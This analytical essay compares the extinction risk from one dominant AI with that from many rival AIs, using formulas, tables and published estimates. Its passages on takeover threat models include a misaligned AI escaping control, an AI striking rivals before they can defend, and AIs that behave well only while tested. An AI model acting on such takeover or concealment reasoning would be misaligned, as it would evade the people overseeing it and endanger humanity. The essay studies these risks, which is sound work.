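Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the result depends on who does the selecting. They argue that the three conditions are a bare minimum, and that natural selection has much less influence when engineers plan ahead, copy ideas from competitors and redesign whole systems at once. They compare AI development to domesticating animals. In an article for Human Progress, Boudry gives the example of dogs, most of which are friendly because breeders have ruthlessly selected against aggression. People might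 do the same with AIs. In the example above, finding and shutting down a tenth of the weakly constrained AIs in each generation would be just enough to make their share shrink (1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99).

But breeding works best when people can detect bad behavior and have a reason to get rid of it. A dog can't easily hide that it bites, but an AI might behave well whenever people test it. Some owners may also want an AI that cheats, if someone else suffers the damage.

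Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral", that is, reproduce without human supervision. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control how AIs reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. They warn that AIs able to evolve might become dangerous long before they are as intelligent as people. Boudry thinks such an ecosystem is further off than they suggest.

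More builders make it harder to keep AIs under a breeder's control, because one careless builder might be enough to start an ecosystem. If each builder had an independent 2 percent chance of losing control of its AI's copying, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 6 percent with three builders and 45 percent with thirty.

### Whether one AI defeats the rest

The first AI to become powerful might try to disable all the others before they can protect themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this possibility with their Lag-Attack-Defense model, which has two AIs. Each goes through a "takeoff" that lasts until it is pursuing its goals independently and can plan an attack or a defense. The lag is how much later the second AI starts its takeoff than the first.

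If takeoff takes a time T, the first AI can complete an attack at T + A, where A is the attack time. With a lag of L and a defense time of D, the second AI has its defense ready at L + T + D. Since T appears on both sides, it cancels out, and the first AI prevails if

A < L + D.

An AI that can defend itself as fast as its rival can attack will still lose, because it starts later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work out two examples in which the three times vary around the averages shown. They don't give units, but we can think of the times as days.

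| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defense time | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | about 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | about 0.3% |

The result can be very sensitive to the lag. In the second example, the first AI would have an even chance of prevailing if the average lag were 27 days instead of 15, and would almost certainly prevail if it were 40. A discovery that put one builder a few weeks further ahead could determine whether the world had one power or several.

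The lag between the first two takeoffs should shrink as more builders join. Suppose each builder's AI starts its takeoff at a random time within the same 360 days. With n builders, the average lag is 360/(n + 1) days, which is 120 days with two builders and about 17 with twenty. If an attack takes 30 days and a defense takes 3, the first AI prevails when it is more than 27 days ahead of the second, which has a probability of (1 − 27/360)^n.

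The same increase in the number of teams raises the risk in the race model. When teams know each other's capabilities, the winner can be only as careful as its lead allows, and its average lead with n teams is μ/(n + 1). The next table compares the two results, with μ and e both set to 1 in the race model.

| Builders | Chance that the first AI causes a disaster | Chance that one AI prevails |
|---|---|---|
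| 2 | 67% | 86% |
| 5 | 83% | 68% |
| 20 | 95% | 21% |

The exact figures depend on illustrative inputs, but the trade-off applies more generally. Extra builders make it more likely that several AIs will survive to check each other, but less likely that any given one will be aligned. The extra builders might still be worth it if one aligned AI in twenty is enough to save humanity, but they probably make things worse if half of the AIs need to be aligned.

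The Lag-Attack-Defense model makes the strong assumption that an attack always succeeds against an AI that hasn't finished its defense and always fails against one that has. Takeoff time cancels out only because of this all-or-nothing rule. Nick Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, argues elsewhere that the shape of the takeoff matters too. He imagines a project with a six-month lead in a takeoff that is slow for nine months and then takes three more to produce a strong superintelligence. The leader would finish three months before its rival reached the fast stage, and might be able to overwhelm a defense that would have held against an equal.

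The model also assumes that AIs can't bargain. In the model's simplest form, the first AI always attacks as soon as it can, and both AIs know which of them is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein drop these two assumptions and find that an AI is less likely to attack if it is unsure whether it is in the lead, because a rival might strike while the AI is preparing an attack instead of a defense. Having more rivals also makes an attack less likely, since the attacker would have to defeat all of them. An AI might also hold back if a failed attack would mean losing valuable trade.

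Secrecy therefore looks helpful both here and in the race model, although uncertainty about strength is one reason states fail to reach agreements and go to war. The difference comes from whether we assume the AIs can make deals they trust. If they can, knowing who is stronger should help them, but otherwise the leader mainly learns that it is safe to attack.

It is also unclear whether attack would be faster than defense. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite cybersecurity research suggesting that attackers have an advantage when both sides invest little. If each side finds one weakness in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attacker can use the one the defender missed. The advantage may shift to the defender as both sides invest more, because the defender can eventually find and fix most of the weaknesses.

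Some potential victims already have a defense in nuclear weapons. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that even an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have trouble overcoming nuclear deterrence. Countries can keep their weapons' control systems off all outside networks, and a takeoff that lasted months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond, though an unexpected leap in capability could still catch it unprepared. If IAPS is right, the leading country might be unable to dominate the world even if no other country had an advanced AI. A misaligned AI might be harder to deter than a government, because it could be willing to lose every city as long as its own computers survived.

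### A single project

If racing is the main danger, the obvious remedy is fewer racers. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. A government project like this could take over the work of several competing companies, which would then have no reason to cut corners to beat each other.

The national project would still have foreign rivals, though, and might treat them with more hostility than the companies had. In the race model, five teams that know each other's capabilities have a 67 percent chance of disaster if μ is 1 and enmity, e, is 0.5. If they merge into two national projects and e rises to 1, the chance is still 67 percent. If merging left e at 0.5, the chance would fall to 42 percent.

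A joint international project could end the race, because a single team would have no rivals. Getting every serious competitor to join and stay would be the hard part. If one country secretly kept its own project going, the others might find out and start racing again, with less trust than before.

A project with a long lead could also spend more time on safety. It could study a worrying model for six months without losing to a competitor that had skipped the study. If it was far enough ahead, it could build an advanced AI and study it before building anything stronger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that some supporters of racing think delay would do little good, because alignment researchers need advanced AIs both to study and to help with the research, but in this case the researchers would already have one. Pausing at that point is much less attractive to a builder with a competitor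 two weeks behind.

Whether the extra time makes people safer depends on how the project uses it. According to the Lag-Attack-Defense model, a long lead also makes the project's AI more likely to defeat all the others, which would leave no independent AI to correct its builders' mistakes.

A single project would also concentrate power in the hands of whoever ran it. The leaders of a government project might already control an army and a police force, and if they secretly made the AI loyal to themselves, no competing builder would have an AI that could stop them. Outside inspectors and a rule that no one can change the AI's instructions alone might reduce the danger, as long as the leaders couldn't abolish both once the AI was powerful enough.

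A large national project would also be an obvious target for sabotage or a preventive war by other countries. Sharing control with them would give them less reason to attack, but safety decisions might take longer as more governments had to agree.

People might also decide that nobody should build such an AI. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer a world with several AIs to one with a single AI, but they don't conclude that we should encourage more builders. More builders would make it harder for humanity to agree never to create AIs that seek power, and harder to find and disable such AIs before they escape. If there were only one project and it stopped after a worrying test result, the danger might end there, but with twenty builders, the other nineteen would have to be persuaded to stop too.

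## The comparison in numbers, and arguments that mix the cases

Adding builders can change both how many powers emerge and how likely each AI is to be aligned. To compare one AI with many, we have to combine these two things with the risk in each case. Let a be the chance that any one AI is aligned with a human principal. If a single AI dominates the world, the risk of extinction is

R(one) = a × R(one aligned) + (1 − a) × R(one misaligned).

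If n AIs share the world and each is aligned or misaligned independently, they are all aligned with probability a^n and all misaligned with probability (1 − a)^n. Otherwise the world is mixed. The risk is then

R(many) = a^n × R(rival principals) + (1 − a)^n × R(many misaligned) + [1 − a^n − (1 − a)^n] × R(mixed).

There is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing everyone (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026), so any inputs are guesses. For illustration, suppose the risk is 2 percent with one aligned AI and 60 percent with one misaligned AI. With five AIs, suppose it is 10 percent if they all serve rival principals, 20 percent in a mixed world, and 70 percent if they are all misaligned.

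If a is 50 percent, a single AI carries a risk of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 31 percent. Five AIs have about a 3 percent chance of all being aligned, the same chance of all being misaligned, and about a 94 percent chance of being mixed. Their risk is 0.03125 × 10 + 0.03125 × 70 + 0.9375 × 20, or about 21 percent.

| Chance that each AI is aligned (a) | One AI | Five independent AIs | Five AIs that all turn out the same | Safer if independent |
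|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 70% | 70% | One |
| 5% | 57% | 59% | 67% | One |
| 10% | 54% | 50% | 64% | Many |
| 30% | 43% | 28% | 52% | Many |
| 50% | 31% | 21% | 40% | Many |
| 70% | 19% | 18% | 28% | Many |
| 90% | 8% | 14% | 16% | One |
| 100% | 2% | 10% | 10% | One |

Five AIs are safer than one between about 6 percent and about 72 percent, and one is safer outside that range. Yet one aligned AI is safer than five aligned AIs (2 percent risk against 10), and one misaligned AI is safer than five misaligned AIs (60 percent against 70). Five are safer within the range only because they are often mixed, and mixed worlds have a fairly low risk in this example.

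If a shared flaw makes all five AIs turn out the same, their risk is always 8 to 10 points higher than that of one AI. If such a common-cause failure is possible but not certain, five AIs can still be safer than one for some values of a, but only if the probability of that failure is below about 60 percent.

Uncertainty about how hard alignment is has a similar effect. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, so that a is 90 percent, or hard, so that a is 10 percent. The average risk is then 31 percent with one AI and 32 percent with five. Using the average a of 50 percent also gives 31 percent for one AI, but only 21 percent for five. Someone very unsure whether anyone will solve alignment should therefore not use an average value of a in the formula for many AIs.

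### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time. It gives the risks when a is 50 percent, and the range of a in which many AIs are safer than one.

| Changed assumption | One AI | Many AIs | Many are safer if a is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 21% | 6–72% |
| One aligned AI: 10% risk, not 2% | 35% | 21% | 6–100% |
| One misaligned AI: 25%, not 60% | 14% | 21% | never |
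| One misaligned AI: 95%, not 60% | 49% | 21% | below 86% |
| Rival principals: 2%, not 10% | 31% | 21% | 6–78% |
| Rival principals: 30%, not 10% | 31% | 22% | 6–66% |
| Mixed world: 5%, not 20% | 31% | 7% | 4–90% |
| Mixed world: 40%, not 20% | 31% | 40% | never |
| Many misaligned AIs: 50%, not 70% | 31% | 21% | below 72% |
| Many misaligned AIs: 90%, not 70% | 31% | 22% | 15–72% |
| Two AIs, not five | 31% | 30% | 36–69% |
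| Twenty AIs, not five | 31% | 20% | 1–69% |
| 50% chance that all turn out the same | 31% | 31% | 16–52% |
| With many builders, a is half as high | 31% | 32% | 26–44% |

In the last row, a is the chance that a single AI would be aligned, and each of the five has half that chance.

The risk from one misaligned AI and the risk in a mixed world affect the result most. At a = 50 percent, one AI becomes safer than five if the risk from one misaligned AI is below about 40 percent or the risk in a mixed world is above about 30 percent. The risk of war between rival principals hardly matters at this value of a, because five AIs rarely all turn out aligned. Even if extinction were certain whenever all five were aligned, the overall risk with five AIs would be only 24 percent.

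At a = 90 percent, rivalry matters much more, because there is a 59 percent chance that all five AIs are aligned. But five AIs would still be slightly more dangerous than one, even if rival principals never harmed anyone. There is a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five is misaligned, and those cases alone contribute a little over 8 percentage points to the total risk.

Greenblatt writes in his notes for Redwood Research that our actions probably shouldn't depend much on whether a misaligned takeover has a 10 or a 90 percent chance of causing literal extinction. That may be true when we are deciding whether to prevent a takeover, which would be terrible either way, but not when we are comparing extinction risks. At a = 50 percent, going from 10 to 90 percent would raise the risk with one AI from 6 to 46 percent.

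But changing only one of these figures may be unrealistic. If one misaligned AI usually spares people, several probably do too, and a mixed world should also be less dangerous. Suppose we lower the risk with one misaligned AI to 25 percent and reduce the risks in the mixed and all-misaligned worlds in the same proportion. At a = 50 percent, the risk is then 13.5 percent with one AI and 9 percent with five, so having many AIs is again safer.

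Giving every mixed world the same risk is another simplification, since one aligned AI out of five probably protects people less than four do. Suppose instead that the risk is 70 percent when no AI is aligned and falls by 12 points for each aligned AI, reaching 10 percent when all five are. The average risk with five AIs is then 70 − 60a, as it was when they all turned out the same, and one AI is safer whatever a is. Five AIs are safer in the original example only because a single aligned AI cuts the risk from 70 to 20 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument for many AIs likewise relies on a minority of aligned AIs being able to provide most of the protection.

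People who disagree about these inputs can test their own. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026) describes an online tool that breaks the ways AI could threaten people into a tree of possibilities. Users set the probabilities, see how much the result changes when they alter an assumption, and compare their views with other people's.

### Figures that reverse the pattern

Another plausible set of inputs reverses the whole pattern. Suppose the ruler served by a single aligned AI is a serious danger, so the extinction risk is 10 percent, while rival leaders cooperate and the risk is only 3 percent. One misaligned AI still has a 60 percent chance of killing everyone, but many misaligned AIs restrain each other a little, which lowers the risk to 50 percent. Mixed worlds are much worse than before, with a risk of 40 percent, because AIs fight over the Earth and some use biological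 weapons.

| Chance that each AI is aligned | One AI | Five independent AIs | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 46% | Many |
| 50% | 35% | 39% | One |
| 90% | 15% | 18% | One |
| 100% | 10% | 3% | Many |

Now five AIs are safer if a is below about 39 percent or above about 94 percent, and one is safer in between. Neither set of figures is clearly more realistic. The first suits someone who thinks a few friendly AIs could protect people and that owners of obedient AIs may fight. The second suits someone who trusts the owners more but expects conflict between friendly and hostile AIs to be deadly.

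### Critch's estimates

In the 2021 discussion of his production-web story, Critch put at least a 10 percent chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century, and caring less about its safety, until everyone died. He put at most about a 3 percent chance on a single "world takeover" in the same period. Both estimates would have been much higher about three years earlier, before computer scientists became more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments began pressing to regulate the industry.

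These figures give the overall chance of each outcome, which includes the chance that the world takes that route at all, so they don't show that many powers are at least three times as dangerous as one. Suppose there were a 90 percent chance of a world with many powers and a 10 percent chance of a world with one. An overall 10 percent risk of extinction from many powers would mean that about 11 percent of such worlds ended in extinction. An overall 3 percent chance of takeover would mean a takeover in 30 percent of the worlds with one power. Also, his 10 percent covers only extinction, whereas a takeover need not kill everyone.

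Critch later became much more pessimistic. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024), he estimated a 35 percent chance that people would lose control of one of the first few AIs with general human-level abilities and go extinct as a result. He thought the loss of control would most likely happen before 2030, and extinction before 2040. He added a further 50 percent chance that people would survive those first AIs but die out as they gradually automated the economy, most likely between 2040 and 2050. That leaves a 15 percent chance of survival.

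He calls the slower route "industrial dehumanization" and describes it as multipolar. His figures give people a 65 percent chance of surviving the loss of control of an early AI, and imply a 77 percent chance (50/65) that the slower route kills them if they do. His estimate for losing control of an early AI rose proportionally more (from at most about 3 percent to 35) than his estimate for the slower route (from at least 10 percent to 50). The earlier and later estimates aren't quite comparable, because the 3 percent was for a takeover by one power and the 35 percent is for extinction, whether or not one power dominates.

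Critch explains the higher figure by challenging the assumption that human owners will protect the conditions they need to live. He expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to accept machines as humanity's successors and to gain power as the economy becomes less human. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thought that more than 1 percent of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10 percent, felt this way. Even an AI that obeys its owner perfectly offers little protection if the owner doesn't much care about surviving.

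If we took 77 percent as the risk with five obedient AIs in the first example, the total risk with five AIs at a = 90 percent would rise from 14 to 54 percent, compared with 8 percent for one AI. But this would count all of his slower route as a failure of obedient AIs, and he says only that the AIs may be obedient. A single ruler who wanted machines to replace people would also be extremely dangerous, so the 2 percent figure for one aligned AI might have to rise too.

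In the comments under *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, one reader asked why the two routes would be separate, since technology powerful enough for a quick loss of control to kill everyone would seem to make a slow economic decline unnecessary. Even if people kept control of their AIs, someone might deliberately or accidentally use that technology to kill everyone first. Critch replied that his 35 percent includes any extinction that follows a loss of control, even if it comes about through the economy. He agreed that extinction within a decade would most likely happen that way, but his other 50 percent also covers slower routes.

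Another reader pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction. The harder problem might then be getting them to agree that they are heading toward it and to agree on what to do. A slow decline would give them many years to work this out with AI's help. Critch's remedy is to strengthen industries that serve people rather than machines, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a reason to keep people alive.

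### The case for many AIs

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* (2025), a post connected with the Foresight Institute, which funds technology projects, lists the dangers of having many powers and of having one. With many powers, more people can get weapons that could threaten civilization, anyone might attempt a takeover, rivals may fail to cooperate, and the United States may lose its chance to spread its values. With one power, the dangers are permanent control by people with the wrong values, stagnation, corruption, a single point of failure, deception by AIs, first strikes by rivals, and the totalitarianism that has often accompanied concentrated power.

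The post concludes that many powers might be the lesser evil and at least deserve more study. But the longer list of dangers from a single power is not much evidence of a higher extinction risk. Permanent control, stagnation, corruption and totalitarianism could make life miserable for centuries without killing everyone. Deception and a single point of failure are more relevant to extinction. The post suggests that one organization would usually spend less on looking for flaws in its AIs than many organizations would together, which would make a misaligned AI more likely to go unnoticed.

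First strikes are harder to classify, because rivals might attack when they expect one country to dominate but several powers still exist. This danger belongs to the transition from many powers to one, which the formula above leaves out. Anyone comparing an attempt to dominate the world with an attempt to keep several powers in balance would therefore have to add the risk of war along the way.

Some of the post's proposals could lower the risk among rival principals. Personal AIs could find potential trading partners, negotiate agreements and test in advance whether everyone would keep them. AIs that could read each other's code might cooperate when people would be too unsure of each other to do so. At a = 50 percent, the first table's figures suggest that lowering this risk would hardly change the total, since all five AIs are rarely aligned. The proposals would help much more if they also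 reduced conflict in mixed worlds.

A commenter on the post adds that people too weak to defeat either of two superintelligences might still decide which of them won. Checks between AIs of unrelated design might also be more convincing, because those AIs seem less likely to be working together. Both are reasons to expect a lower risk in mixed worlds, but neither would apply if an AI could kill everyone before people chose a side.

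### What each argument assumes

Many of the disagreements are easier to follow once we separate the cases. For each position, the table lists the assumptions about one AI and about many, and the main bad outcomes considered.

| Position | One AI | Many AIs | Bad outcomes considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Misaligned | Misaligned, and able to act together | Extinction |
| Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research | Misaligned | Misaligned | Deaths, with a separate estimate for extinction |
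| Carlsmith | Misaligned | Misaligned | Permanent loss of human power |
| Davidson on human and AI takeover | Obeys a ruler or is misaligned | Not compared | Any bad future |
| Herd | Obeys its owner | Obey rival owners | Extinction or permanent dystopia |
| Critch's production web | Not the main concern | Serve rival firms, imperfectly | Extinction |
| Shulman's reply to Critch | Not the main concern | Honest advisers to rival governments | Extinction |
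| Kulveit and colleagues | Not needed for the argument | Do what their operators ask | Disempowerment, possibly extinction |
| Assadi | Misaligned and quickly dominant | Misaligned but own property | Extinction or human slavery |
| Wu | Hostile, helpful or in between | Hostile, helpful or mixed | Harm to humanity as a whole |
| Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein | Has a 10 percent chance of being aligned | One in ten is aligned | Disempowerment and extinction |
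| *Multipolar AI is Underrated* | Mostly serves one organization | Serve many different people and groups | Tyranny, stagnation, war and accidents |

Herd and Assadi could both be right, since Herd argues that many obedient AIs are more dangerous than one, and Assadi argues that many misaligned AIs are safer than one. Shulman and Critch disagree more directly, because both discuss rival powers whose AIs mostly try to serve them. But part of their dispute is over whether those AIs are really aligned, which determines which row of figures applies.

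Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein say that a reader who thinks one AI is safer can reverse their recommendations. Their example treats the chance that a single AI is safe as roughly the chance that it is aligned. A 10 percent chance of alignment then means a 90 percent risk, so many AIs are safer if the risk in a mixed world is below 90 percent. If a misaligned single AI instead carries the 60 percent risk given in the first table, the overall risk from a single AI falls to 54 percent, and many AIs are safer only if the risk in a mixed world is below 54 percent.

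*Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity* is one of the few comparisons with numbers. It gives a two-thirds chance that the leading AI project tries to dominate the world, and a one-third chance that it tries to bring about a world with several powers. It puts the risk of existential catastrophe at three-quarters in the first case and one-quarter in the second, for a total risk of about 58 percent (2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/4).

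The essay compares attempts to reach each kind of world, not the worlds themselves once reached. The route to domination is riskier partly because it involves cutting corners on safety, which lowers *a*. A single dominant power that emerged from a careful joint project would not carry that extra risk. The essay also counts any permanent disempowerment of humanity as a catastrophe, so the 58 percent is not an estimate of the risk of extinction.

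### Recurring errors

A common mistake is to compare one misaligned AI with many aligned ones. In the first example, this means comparing a 60 percent risk with a 10 percent risk and concluding that many AIs are six times safer. The opposite mistake is to compare one aligned AI with many misaligned ones, a 2 percent risk with a 70 percent risk, and conclude that one AI is 35 times safer. In both comparisons, most of the difference comes from alignment.

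*Why They Disagree* comes close to the first mistake when it argues that many narrow AIs are safer than one superintelligence. Narrow AIs, which do only particular jobs, are also weaker and easier to control, so their safety may not come from there being many of them. The study also argues that open source and competition keep rivals nearly equal. This shows at most that there may be many powers, not that any of them will protect people.

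It is easy to make the opposite mistake when describing a world government that uses a superintelligence to monitor everyone and stop dangerous projects, because the description assumes that the AI obeys the government. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish this case from an AI that escapes human control. A state with a decisive advantage could replace the present anarchy between countries with a hierarchy, but an AI that escaped could put itself at the top instead. Both worlds have one dominant power, but the example gives the first a 2 percent risk and the second a 60 percent risk.

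Treating aligned AIs as safe is a related mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that aligning every leading AI would by itself remove only one of the five dangers they describe, a takeover by misaligned AI. The other four would remain, although aligned AIs might help reduce them. In the formula, raising a to 100 percent still leaves a risk of 2 percent with one AI and 10 percent with many.

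Counting tyranny or disempowerment as extinction can also reverse a comparison of extinction risks. Axios notes that some people use "p(doom)", the probability of doom, to mean the chance of literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization. Suppose the chance of some kind of doom is 40 percent with one AI and 30 percent with several. If everyone dies in a quarter of the dooms with one AI and in half of those with several, the risk of extinction is 10 percent with one and 15 percent with several. Someone who compared only the chances of doom would wrongly conclude that one AI is more likely to cause extinction.

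Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shift between disempowerment and extinction when they say that having many AIs makes people less likely to be disempowered and also more likely to survive. The two outcomes often go together, but either can happen without the other. Carlsmith avoids mixing them by estimating only the permanent loss of human power, so his figures can't be used as estimates of extinction risk.

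People also confuse having many builders with having many powers. Suppose that going from two builders to five lowers each AI's chance of being aligned from 50 to 40 percent. Suppose it also lowers the chance that one AI defeats the rest from 86 to 68 percent, as in the earlier example of builders starting at random times. If one AI prevails, we use the formula for one AI, and otherwise the formula for two or five. With the first set of risks, the total risk rises from about 31 to 33 percent, because with five builders one AI still usually dominates, and that AI is now less likely to be aligned.

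The reverse confusion appears in *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, which counts a joint project by the nuclear powers as multipolar. The project builds one superintelligence to please all their governments, whose wishes then shape the future. Several states would share control, but there is only one AI when AIs are counted by their goals. If it were misaligned, there would be no other superintelligence to oppose it.
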